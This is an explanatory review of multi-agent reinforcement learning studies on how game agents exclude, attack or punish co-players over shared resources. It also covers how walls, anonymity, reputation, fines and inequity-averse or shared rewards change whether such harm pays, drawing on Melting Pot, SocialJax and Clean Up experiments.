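An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch risks losing it to a co-player. It can reduce that risk by keeping co-players away, which economists call exclusion. Exclusion turns a common-pool resource, which anyone can use up, into a private good with a single owner.

If a beam removes rivals for only 25 steps, an agent defending a patch has to keep attacking, because the rivals can walk back as soon as they return to play. The defender gets the apples they would have taken. As long as it keeps them out, it also has a reason to harvest with restraint, because leaving the last apple unpicked is worth much more to a lone agent than to one of several sharing the patch.

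Suppose a patch can supply 0.1 apples per step for 1,000 steps if the agents always leave enough to regrow. Three agents that harvest as fast as they can get 60 apples in total before the patch dies. If one agent instead excludes the other two, it spends 5 steps on each tag, and each rival comes back after 40 steps (25 out of play and 15 walking). Tagging takes up a quarter of the agent's time, so it collects about 75 apples.

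| | Owner | Each rival | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harvest as fast as they can | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All harvest with restraint | 33 | 33 | 100 |
| One agent excludes the others | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The owner gains by excluding its rivals even if they would have shown restraint. The group gets more than it would by destroying the patch, but less than it would by sharing it carefully, because the owner spends so much time making about 50 tags.

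Driving off eleven rivals that return this often would take more than all of the owner's time. Walls make defence easier because intruders have to come through a known opening. If tagging each intruder at the entrance takes only 2 steps, the owner can hold off all eleven using 55% of its time, or less if one shot hits several of them.

### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues tested exclusion in a harvesting game with twelve agents, only one of which could tag others. Over many episodes, this agent learned to control a territory on the open map. It stayed in a smaller area than the other agents and collected more apples. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples in its territory, while the others depleted most of the rest of the map.

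Tagging harmed rivals and benefited the tagger, whether or not it also taught rivals to stay away. The tagger had no walls to help it, so it probably couldn't have held its territory if all eleven rivals had kept trying to get in. Most of them must have spent much of their time elsewhere.

Exclusion was unusually safe in this experiment because the other agents couldn't fire back. The tagger's exact gain is also unclear, because Perolat and colleagues compared its harvest with those of its co-players, which lost access to the territory and had to compete for what was left. Some of the difference therefore reflects their losses.

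People also divide shared resources into territories. Perolat and colleagues cite examples from real fisheries and a laboratory game in which participants often cooperated by splitting up the resource. If everyone accepts the borders, nobody has to keep attacking to enforce them.

### Walls and inequality

In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag. Perolat and colleagues trained them on four maps. Three maps had apples in the same places and differed only in their walls. The fourth had one entrance per region, but the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster.

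| Map | Inequality | What happened to the early leader? |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance per region | Higher | Its lead eventually faded |
| One entrance per region, one richer region | Higher | It stayed ahead |
| Three entrances per region | Lower | It had no lasting advantage |
| No walls | Lower | It had no lasting advantage |

According to Perolat and colleagues, the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes did so because it was the first to learn how to keep others out of a region. When the regions were equally rich, the other agents eventually caught up, perhaps because they learned to hold regions that were just as good. When one region was richer, an agent that held it could keep earning more than the others could elsewhere.

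The lasting lead is stronger evidence than the one that faded. If we pick the best of twelve agents early in training, we should expect its lead to shrink somewhat even if only luck put it ahead. Luck is a much less likely explanation when an agent stays ahead throughout training.

The equality score doesn't measure whether the same agents keep winning. If four agents each hold an equally rich region and the other eight get nothing, equality is 0.33 whether the same four win every time or the winners change. Perolat and colleagues therefore also followed individual agents. They compared the maps by how evenly agents shared the apples, so the comparison doesn't show whether easier exclusion increased the total harvest.

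### Guarding a room alone or with a partner

Commons Harvest: Closed, an environment in the Melting Pot suite, has two rooms of apples, each with a single entrance that one agent can defend. According to Leibo and colleagues, who introduced the suite in 2021, agents inside the rooms can learn to tag invaders coming down the corridor. Agents that can defend their room then have an incentive to harvest it sustainably.

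In one test scenario, two focal agents start inside the rooms while five background agents try to get in. These visitors never tag anyone, but they harvest unsustainably, so the focal agents need to keep them out or risk losing all their future apples. Agapiou and colleagues consider it relatively easy to keep the visitors out if the focal agents notice them in time.

In another scenario, the background agents do tag, and they harvest sustainably if they take over a room. A focal agent that loses its room can try to return, but it usually has to get past the agent that removed it, which now guards the corridor. A 25-step removal can therefore have lasting effects if the attacker also gains an easily defended position.

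The main Melting Pot score does not measure how unequally rewards are split. If two of five focal agents hold the rooms and collect 300 apples each while the other three get nothing, the average is 120, the same as if all five collected 120 each. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that agents could instead take turns harvesting, but they have never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

In Commons Harvest: Partnership, a room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to defend it. Each has to trust the other to guard an entrance and to leave enough apples for them to regrow. An agent has less reason to tag its partner than an outsider, because tagging the partner leaves one entrance open.

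Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents had difficulty learning this kind of trust, so they made reliable partners for the tests by penalizing the background agents during training for crossing the middle of the room. These agents learned to stay on their own sides, which left each with half a room and one entrance to defend, as in Closed. They still did so in the tests, where there was no penalty. The tests can therefore measure whether a focal agent cooperates with a good partner, even though the background agents never learned to trust anyone.

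Restraint makes less sense when agents cannot defend their area. In a 2021 scenario, four focal agents faced twelve others that tagged frequently and harvested unsustainably. Leibo and colleagues advised the focal agents to collect apples as quickly as possible and largely give up on sustainability once invaders got in.

### Do walls help in newer experiments?

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained agents on all three versions of Commons Harvest. They also varied how much an agent valued a reward to a co-player compared with the same reward to itself. The mean returns were:

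| Value of a co-player's reward | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 1 (common reward) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

When agents were rewarded individually, the rooms made almost no difference, and an average of fewer than two apples remained on each map. This suggests the agents did not learn to guard rooms and harvest them sustainably. When agents gave a small weight to their co-players' rewards, returns rose sharply in Closed and Partnership but hardly changed in Open. Guo and colleagues explain that restraint is harder without separate areas.

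The result for individual rewards seems to conflict with the 2017 experiments, but each agent learned separately in those experiments. In the main *SocialJax* training runs, all agents shared one neural network, so none could learn to guard a room before the others did.

Rooms can also limit damage when nobody guards them. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on individual rewards with agents trained on a common reward. In Open, one agent trained on individual rewards severely reduced the others' returns, but in Closed it took more than one. After emptying one room, an agent had to find the entrance to the other before it could do more damage.

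Depletion is still common in recent tests. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues tested teams of language models in an extended version of Commons Harvest, and every team eventually used up the resource.

### Territory and permanent removal

In Melting Pot's Territory games, the walls are the resource. An agent claims a wall by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint up to two squares. If nobody paints over it, the paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. A wall painted at the start of a 1,000-step episode therefore yields about 9.75. In the 2021 version, the wait was 100 steps instead of 25.

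Two hits from the beam permanently destroy a wall, leaving open floor that nobody can claim. Two hits also remove an agent for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed.

Suppose removing a rival increases the attacker's reward by 0.1 per step, and the episode lasts 1,000 steps. The table shows the total gain and its discounted value at the moment of the attack, using a discount factor of 0.99.

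| Removal | Time without the rival | Total gain | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 25 steps | 25 steps | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Permanent, at step 200 | 800 steps | 80 | 10.0 |
| Permanent, at step 900 | 100 steps | 10 | 6.3 |

At step 200, permanent removal brings 32 times as much reward as a 25-step removal. But an agent with this discount factor, which Leibo and colleagues used in their 2021 tests, values it only about 4.5 times as much, because most of the extra reward comes much later.

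Permanent removal also makes attacks worthwhile in larger groups, where the survivors share the gain. With nine agents and severe scarcity, an attack that removes a rival for 25 steps is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 3 steps. If the rival is gone for the remaining 800 steps, the attack can take up to 100 steps and still be worthwhile.

In Territory, removing a victim for only 25 steps would gain the attacker almost nothing from the victim's walls, because the victim would be back by the time the new paint dried and could paint over it. Permanent removal gives the attacker time to earn rewards from the walls, although other agents may claim some of them first.

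### How one invasion can spread

In Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms. They can easily live in peace by painting their own walls and staying where they are, but they can also break through the walls and invade each other's rooms.

Suppose each room has 20 painted walls. At step 200, an agent destroys two of its neighbour's walls to break into the next room, then removes the neighbour. It repaints the other 18 walls, which start to yield reward about 40 steps later. By the end of the episode, the agent has gained about 137 (18 × 0.01 × 760) and the neighbour has lost 160 (20 × 0.01 × 800), so the group has lost about 23.

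An invader in Territory gives up very little reward during an attack, because the walls it has painted keep producing rewards while it is away. The main danger is that another agent will take those walls. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent can't collect apples while it chases a rival.

This danger can also spread the conflict. Agapiou and colleagues explain that once an agent leaves its room, a neighbour has reason to invade it. That neighbour then leaves its own room undefended, which gives another agent a reason to invade. Each break-in destroys more walls, so the survivors have less left to win.

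If removal lasts long enough, even a slight suspicion of being attacked can justify striking first. In the earlier example of striking first amid plenty, where removal lasted 25 steps, the chance of being attacked had to be above 20%. If removal lasts for the remaining 800 steps, that threshold falls to about 0.6%.

An idle agent can also lead to an invasion. In one test scenario, eight focal agents share the map with an idle background agent. If they remove it and divide its territory equally, each gets 12.5% more. But Agapiou and colleagues warn that whichever agent takes over the idle agent's room will probably have too much territory to defend, which may tempt its neighbours to invade.

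Agents may stay peaceful in this scenario only because they haven't noticed that their neighbour is defenceless. To check for this, Agapiou and colleagues use another scenario in which one focal agent meets eight idle ones and can safely take a very large territory. If agents do well with one idle neighbour but fail to take advantage of eight, they probably missed the opportunity in both cases.

Peaceful borders are harder to establish in Territory: Inside Out, where five agents start outside a maze that changes every episode and have to settle their borders as they meet. In one scenario, four focal agents do well by tolerating a background agent that claims a moderate territory and mostly leaves its neighbours alone. But a single focal agent facing four such neighbours can do well by claiming a large territory, because they only sometimes defend themselves.

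## Does it matter what agents can see of one another?

An agent can't take advantage of a defenceless neighbour it hasn't noticed, so what agents observe can change whether they gain from harming others. Seeing more can raise or lower that gain, because the same information may help an attacker find a target and help the victim find the attacker.

| What an agent can observe | How this can make harm more profitable | How this can make harm less profitable |
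|---|---|---|
| Resources and nearby rivals | The attacker finds targets sooner | The target sees the attack coming and gets away |
| Who each co-player is | The attacker can pick the most valuable target | The victim can retaliate against the right agent |
| What each co-player did earlier | The attacker learns who never fights back | Third parties can avoid or punish the attacker |
| What each co-player earned | An attacker that wants a lead knows whom to attack | Fairness schemes can penalize agents for getting ahead |

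### Seeing resources and rivals

In most Melting Pot games, an agent sees nine squares ahead, five to either side and only one behind, which leaves a blind spot that an attacker can use. In *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), the impostor has a freezing beam that reaches two squares ahead, so it can hit a crewmate from behind without entering the crewmate's view.

Agents with better sight don't necessarily do more harm. In Bejjani and colleagues' evolution experiment, sighted agents attacked half as often as blind ones but killed at about the same rate.

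Seeing an attack coming helps an agent only if it has room to escape. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) reports that agents in Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game, zapped each other more when walls divided the map into four quadrants. The walls made zaps harder to escape but also forced agents to compete for local berries, and either effect could explain the increase.

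Limited visibility can also protect a resource. In Factory of the Commons, an agent that preserves a cube can get ten apples from ten uses. Hiding the cube from a co-player that would use it up deprives that co-player of at most two apples. Agapiou and colleagues describe a similar problem in a Chemistry game, where agents earn rewards by running reactions. In one test, the focal agents need to keep some energy away from co-players whose reaction uses it up quickly.

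### Knowing who attacked

Gathering has only two agents, so it is clear who fired. In a larger group of agents that look alike, a victim may retaliate against the wrong one.

Suppose three agents share 0.30 apples per step, an attack takes 5 steps, and a tag removes its target for 25 steps. Each agent collects 0.10 apples per step when all three are present and 0.15 when one of the others is removed. An attacker gains 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 apples and gives up 0.50 while attacking, for a net gain of 0.75. If the victim tags the attacker in return, the attacker loses 2.5 apples, more than three times that net gain.

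Now suppose the victim always retaliates, but picks one of the other two agents at random. Half the time, the victim tags the attacker, who loses 2.5 apples. Otherwise, the victim tags the innocent agent, and the attacker gains another 1.25. On average, retaliation takes 0.625 apples from the attacker and leaves a profit of 0.125, so anonymity makes the attack worthwhile in this example.

### Knowing what others did and earned

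Recognising a co-player is more useful if an agent also knows how that co-player behaved. In one Boat Race test, a focal agent has five possible partners, four that flail and one that paddles. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that it can find the paddler by trying a new partner in each race, or by watching the other boats during the first race and choosing its later partners accordingly. By watching, it avoids most of the penalties for paddling beside a flailer.

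Some games make past behaviour visible even to agents that weren't watching. In Melting Pot's version of Allelopathic Harvest, an agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted, and may turn white when it eats.

An agent that wants to score higher than the others needs at least an estimate of their scores. An agent that learns only from its own apples has less use for that information, although it gains more by removing a fast collector than a slow one. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues tell the language models in the harvest game that they will never see each other's scores. The models could still estimate them by watching which apples the others eat, once they have learned the reward for each colour and stage of ripeness.

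### Clean Up with and without anonymity

The best evidence on anonymity comes from Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Five players share a small map with an orchard at one end and a river at the other. Each apple gives its eater a reward, but pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples. In the version for learning agents, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is

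$$0.03\times\frac{0.32-F}{0.32}$$

where $F$ is the polluted fraction of the river. The chance is 3% with a clean river, 1.5% when 16% of it is polluted, and zero from 32% upwards. Players can't clean and eat at the same time, because the river is too far from the orchard. Each therefore does best if the others do the cleaning.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) measured people's incentive to defect in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. They counted players as cooperating if they cleaned for at least 76 steps. When all five players cooperated, each ate about 372 apples on average, but a lone defector ate 466. When nobody cooperated, each ate about 110, while a lone cooperator ate 150. Players therefore had an incentive to defect when everyone else cooperated (greed), but not when everyone else defected (fear).

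The researchers put 120 people into groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups played the anonymous episodes first. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all co-players had the same colour, and players saw only their own bar.

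McKee and colleagues also trained 120 learning agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. The averages per episode were:

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Group's cleaning steps | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
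| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People earned 25% more when they could identify each other, and agents earned 78% more. The scores of people and agents aren't directly comparable, because people played longer episodes with different growth rates.

When they were identifiable, both people and agents took turns cleaning the river more often and divided it into territories less often. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that turn-taking is easier to learn. Apples soon become scarcer after a cleaner leaves the river unless someone else takes over, so seeing a cleaner leave becomes a reliable signal to start cleaning.

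### What the anonymity result depends on

The agents did not learn to care about their reputation on their own. The researchers gave them a reward for it:

$$r=r_e-\alpha\max(\bar c-c,0)-\beta\max(c-\bar c,0)$$

Here $r_e$ is the ordinary reward from the game, $c$ is a running measure of how much the agent has recently cleaned, and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The researchers set $\alpha$ between 2.4 and 3.0 and $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20. With typical values, an agent one unit below the average loses about 2.7 per step, compared with about 0.18 for an agent one unit above it. An agent that sees others cleaning therefore has a strong reason to clean as well.

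This added reward depends on how much the others clean, not on which of them does it. For the agents, anonymity meant worse information about cleaning. McKee and colleagues say that agents received no information about cleaning more than nine squares away, while the 2025 paper, which reports the same results, describes the information as very noisy. Either change would weaken the incentive to keep up with the group. In the experiment with people, anonymous players lost both the colours and the bars, so the results don't show whether knowing who is who would have been enough without a record of what each player did.

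Hughes and colleagues present the 2025 version as a test of whether learning agents can reproduce a pattern found in people. They allow that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and do not claim that concern for reputation is necessarily why people cooperate here. But in a questionnaire, people said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.03 against 1.82 on a seven-point scale), which fits the reputation explanation.

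Hughes and colleagues also argue that most other models of cooperation in Clean Up would be unaffected by anonymity, because they don't depend on agents' identities. That reason seems insufficient, since their own added reward doesn't depend on identities either. A model that rewards agents for fairness might also do worse if its information about others' rewards became noisy.

These studies measure contributions to a public good, not attacks for gain. Players could fine each other, but the researchers didn't vary the fine. In the experiment with people, a player gave up 4 points to make someone else lose 40, and the target could go on eating apples, so fining brought no immediate profit. People who clean more when others can identify them might also attack less, but Clean Up doesn't test this.

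### When reputation makes agents cooperate

A reputation lets agents respond to how another agent has treated others, even if they have never met it. Most experiments on reputation use simpler games than Clean Up. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for example, agents meet random partners in a donation game, where helping reduces the helper's payoff but benefits the partner. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with a fixed probability and otherwise treats the partner as good.

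Suppose helping lowers an agent's reward by 0.3 and raises its partner's by 0.5, and agents help everyone they don't know to have a bad reputation. An agent that always helps gains 0.2 per meeting. One that never helps gains 0.5 whenever its partner doesn't see its bad reputation. An agent therefore gains more by never helping, unless partners see reputations more than 60% of the time.

The rule for assigning reputations matters as well. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had 500 Q-learners play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with random partners. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's. The table shows the reputation an agent received for each choice:

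| Rule | Cooperate with a good partner | Defect against a good partner | Cooperate with a bad partner | Defect against a bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Under both successful rules, an agent could defect against a bad partner and keep its good reputation, whereas under the other two it got a bad reputation for doing so. Cooperation spread quickly once enough agents had learned to treat good and bad partners differently, and Stern Judging needed fewer such agents than Simple Standing.

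*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a less encouraging study from 2021, in which Q-learners with public reputations learned to cooperate only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward. Chiva Gil found that the choice of learning algorithm made a large difference, so the earlier failure may have been due more to how those agents learned than to the limits of reputation.

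Agents can also learn what should count as a good reputation. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Song, Huang and colleagues trained groups of ten agents that judged their partners and shared these judgements with neighbours in a network. The agents' only rewards came from the game they were playing. In the donation game, cooperation fell sharply when agents couldn't share judgements, and didn't develop when they couldn't use their own experience of a partner.

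Song and colleagues also tested Coins, where taking a partner's coin is closer to harm for gain than refusing to help or clean is. Cooperation improved only moderately. In another test, a trained agent played with simple agents that followed fixed strategies. It cooperated slightly less with partners that always cooperated, but it did not exploit them fully, apparently because that would have hurt its reputation with the rest of the group.

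Language models respond to reputation too. *SODE* (2026) reports that they cooperated more with partners that had high public scores, and that reasoning models distinguished between partners more than instruction-tuned models did.

### Reputation and witnesses in games with attacks

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of view range, identity or the visibility of attacks in a game where learning agents can tag each other for gain. Wu comes closest, having varied how widely agents in a harvest game shared their opinions of each other, but all agents could see five squares in every direction.

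An agent's opinion of a co-player fell if the agent saw it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. The opinion rose if the co-player stood next to one of those apples and left it alone. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation did not change the shooter's reputation. Agents saw co-players they thought badly of in red and all others in yellow. Wu compared agents that kept their opinions private, agents that averaged them with those of agents within five squares, and agents that averaged them across the whole group.

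When the whole group shared opinions, agents aimed more of their shots at co-players with bad reputations. The group also collected more apples than in the other two conditions, but the apples were less evenly distributed and agents spent slightly more time out of play. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover.

Tagging an agent that has a bad reputation removes a competitor for apples and doesn't harm the attacker's reputation. Agents may therefore have used shared opinions to learn whom they could safely attack for their own gain, although Wu treats these attacks as punishment.

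The large gain over agents without reputations is harder to interpret because agents with reputations also received a reward for having a good one. A perfect reputation earned an agent as much reward at each step as eating an apple. Agents may have spared apples and co-players mainly to earn this reward. The comparison between the three ways of sharing opinions is more informative because all three included the added reward.

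In Hidden Agenda, if an active crewmate outside the beam's range sees the impostor freeze someone, all active players vote, and any player who gets at least half the votes is out for the rest of the game. Kopparapu and colleagues didn't test a version without this rule, and they rewarded the impostor for each crewmate it froze, so we can't tell from the game whether witnesses make attacks unprofitable.

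Results from Kopparapu and colleagues suggest that witnesses are of little use if they can't work out who the attacker is. In all ten training runs with standard learning agents, the impostor came to win mainly by freezing crewmates. The researchers then trained agents to predict each player's hidden role, using the true roles as feedback during training only. The impostor still won mainly by freezing crewmates in five of ten runs, but the crewmates won mainly by voting it out in three and by finishing their task in two. Crewmates did better in runs where they learned early to identify the impostor. In some runs, crewmates learned to move in pairs, and the impostor learned to freeze only those that were alone.

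## Which rules and reward schemes stop harm from paying?

Witnesses deter an attacker only if somebody acts on what they saw. A designer can instead penalize agents for attacking, or change the rewards they learn from so that an attacker loses reward when its victim does.

### Putting a price on the attack

In the earlier two-agent example, an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25. The attacker's largest gain is 2 apples, when the supply is 0.20 apples per step. A penalty of 2 apples per attack would therefore make attacking unprofitable at every level of supply, while a penalty of 1 would leave it profitable between 0.10 and 0.27 apples per step. The penalty has to rise with the removal time, and would need to be 9.5 apples if an attack removed the rival for 100 steps.

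In their 2018 versions of Harvest and Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine. An agent that hits another with the beam loses 1 and the target loses 50, while a miss carries no penalty. An apple is worth 1, so the fine is 20 times the 2.5 apples that a victim loses through a 25-step removal at a supply of 0.20. But the target stays in play and keeps eating, so an attacker that learns only from its own reward can gain from a fine only if the target then changes its behaviour, for example by leaving a patch. In HarvestPatch, which used the same penalties, selfish agents soon stopped firing.

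These reward losses give an agent that wants a lead over others an incentive to attack. In a group of five, one fine lowers the attacker's reward by 1 and the average reward of its co-players by 12.5, so the attacker's reward relative to that average rises by 11.5.

### One beam for punishment and predation

Agents can use the beam both to prey on co-players and to stop those that take too much. Removing it would protect victims but also leave over-harvesters unchecked. In the 2017 harvesting game, agents without a beam were more likely to use up the apples. A better rule would keep agents from gaining by predation while still letting them punish over-harvesters.

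In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents gain points for hitting rule-breakers with a beam and lose points for hitting anyone else. Eight agents gather berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and from 100 steps after eating it, an agent gets only 1 point per berry. An agent that hits a co-player loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. But if the target has eaten a forbidden berry, it appears to the others in a different colour, and the attacker receives the 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

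If an attacker thinks its target is marked with probability $p$, it expects $35p-20$ points from a hit, so it should fire only if $p$ is above about 57%.

Agents soon learned to stop hitting unmarked co-players. Hits on marked agents first rose as agents became better at punishing, then fell as agents learned to avoid forbidden berries. When no berries were forbidden, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous ones, because the poison took effect so long after they ate it.

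In some populations where only the poisonous berry was forbidden, agents later went back to hitting unmarked co-players. When the researchers also forbade a harmless berry, punishment stayed accurate, perhaps because agents had more early practice at punishing.

This was an easy test of whether a penalty stops predation. Berries grew back quickly, so agents had little reason to compete, and a hit did not remove the target from play. Attacking an unmarked co-player would have gained an agent little even without the 20-point penalty. The scheme also turns punishment into profitable harm, because an agent that hits a rule-breaker gets a reward whether or not the target behaves better afterwards. It also works only if the environment can recognise the offence.

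### A warning before the penalty

Allelopathic Harvest has no such judge. Sixteen agents share 348 berry plants, which ripen faster when more of them have the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, but all of them would rather eat than plant. According to Agapiou and colleagues, agents can use the beam either to punish or to compete for berries.

Under the rule, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that others can see. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and takes 10 points from it. If no second hit comes in that time, the mark fades.

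The victim of a single stray shot therefore loses some time but no points, and the mark lets other agents add the heavier penalty. However, the same agent can land both hits, and the target need not have done anything wrong. An attacker loses only time by firing, including a 4-step wait before it can fire again. Since a frozen rival can't eat, the first hit already gives the attacker 25 steps without it, as much as a tag does in the 2017 harvesting game. The rival's 10-point loss doesn't help the attacker unless the attacker wants a lead. The two stages therefore limit the damage from one hit without making that hit less profitable.

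*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) left the beam unchanged but altered the agents' rewards for using it. Each agent saw a public record of when agents had hit a co-player within range and when they had held back. From this record, it learned to predict whether the group would hit an agent in a given situation. It then received a bonus for hitting a co-player when it predicted the group would, and a penalty twice as large for hitting one when it predicted the group wouldn't.

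Groups of these agents earned more than ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used the beam, not from firing it less.

The size of the penalty probably matters. In one test, Vinitsky and colleagues set both the bonus and the penalty at 0.9, slightly less than the reward for an apple. An agent could then profit from a hit the group disapproved of if the hit gained it one more apple. Returns in Clean Up fell slightly but were still higher than those of ordinary learners.

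How well a scheme like this works depends on the group's early habits. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents may first learn a pattern as simple as hitting anyone who might compete for a visible berry, in which case the bonus rewards those attacks. Some groups also settled on planting blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

### Making agents dislike inequality

Agents also become less interested in harming others if they lose something by getting ahead. Hughes and colleagues used a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning either less or more than others. If agent $i$ in a group of $N$ receives $r_i$, its utility is

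$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much an agent loses by being behind, and $\beta$ sets how much it loses by being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call these simplified models of envy and guilt.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0. An agent has 5 apples and its four co-players have 10 each, so its utility is 5 − (5/4) × 20 = −20. If it gives up an apple to fine one of them, it has 4 left and is 6 behind each of the other three, but its utility rises to 4 − (5/4) × 18 = −18.5. If it fines all four, its utility rises to 1.

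In a Markov game, agents receive rewards at different steps, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade over time:

$$e_i^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_i^{t-1}+r_i^t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ and a second parameter, $\lambda$, determine how fast the total fades. Because the agent makes the comparison at every step, even a small $\beta$ can matter. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, one apple adds 1 to the total at first, then 0.95, and so on, for a sum of 20. With $\beta=0.05$, an agent that stays ahead of all its co-players therefore loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 by eating the apple, which cancels the reward it gained. The strongest results came with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

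The two kinds of aversion helped in different games, each with five agents:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Agents averse to being ahead | Two of the five cleaned consistently, and the group earned much more | Small improvement when all five were averse |
| Agents averse to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, agents quickly discover that when they are ahead, they can reduce their lead by cleaning, which grows apples for the others to eat. Agents that dislike being behind can fine a co-player, but a fine does not show the co-player how to clean, which may be why these agents achieved nothing there.

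In Harvest, an agent that takes too much immediately pulls ahead, which gives a co-player that dislikes being behind a reason to fine it right away. Hughes and colleagues think that over-harvesters may attract most of the fines because harvesting with restraint also keeps an agent out of the way, and because agents that fine others avoid provoking each other. In both games, the benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality.

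Fining saved apples in Harvest, but Hughes and colleagues report that the agents lost huge amounts to fines even though they ate far more apples. Each fine takes 51 points from the group, so a group in which one agent issues six fines per episode must harvest 306 more apples to make up the loss. Removing an agent wastes much less when apples are very scarce, because the remaining agents eat what the removed agent would have taken.

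Aversion to earning less than others also gives agents a reason to harm co-players that have done nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues tested this with two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all of the richer agent's uneaten apples, but it gained none by doing so. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but agents averse to earning less did.

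Agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit. In Cleanup, a selfish co-player can eat apples while they clean, and the aversion worked only when most of the group had it.

### When agents are unequal

These schemes treat unequal rewards as a sign that an agent is behaving badly, which can be wrong if some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality*, the 2026 paper that used a ten-agent Harvest game, also tested this case by giving five agents 0.5 for each apple and five agents 1.5. Agents could also gain apples by attacking, because the beam removed its target for 25 steps.

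With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents kept falling behind and eventually stopped moving altogether. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

*Fairness over Equality* also reports on a related scheme, social value orientation, that penalizes an agent when the balance between its reward and the average of the others departs from a target, here equality. High-reward and low-reward agents fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. This suggests that the scheme gave low-reward agents a new reason to attack, and that they were targeting high-reward agents to close the gap.

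The researchers made three changes. The most important was to judge each agent against its own range of rewards:

$$\text{Adjusted total}=\frac{\text{current total}-\text{lowest total so far}}{\text{highest total so far}-\text{lowest total so far}}$$

All of these are the agent's own running totals. Suppose a low-reward agent has a total of 5 and a range from 0 to 10, while a high-reward agent has a total of 15 and a range from 0 to 30. The raw gap is 10, but both score 0.5 on the new measure, so neither is worse off than the other by that measure.

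They also let the strength of the fairness term differ between agents, so that those with more influence over the environment could face a stricter standard. They dropped the assumption that every agent can always see everyone's rewards. Instead, an agent learns a co-player's rewards when that co-player is in view. For the others, it uses the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

With these changes, agents in the unequal Harvest game spent more time in play than under the original schemes, and the two types no longer differed in how long they spent out of play. In Coins, both agents learned to collect only their own colour, even though one earned three times as much per coin. Agents with only local information did about as well as agents that could see everyone's rewards.

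The new measure has a weakness when attacks cause the inequality. An agent that others have kept out of play since the start has a low maximum, so a few apples can put it near the top of its own range. It then appears to be doing well, so its attackers have little reason to feel guilty.

### How much reward would agents have to share?

Reward sharing is a more direct remedy, because an attacker then loses part of what its victim loses. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) asks how much sharing is enough. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ ends up with

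$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If $s$ is 1, agents are fully selfish. If it is $1/n$, they all receive the group average. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent does better by cooperating, whatever the others do.

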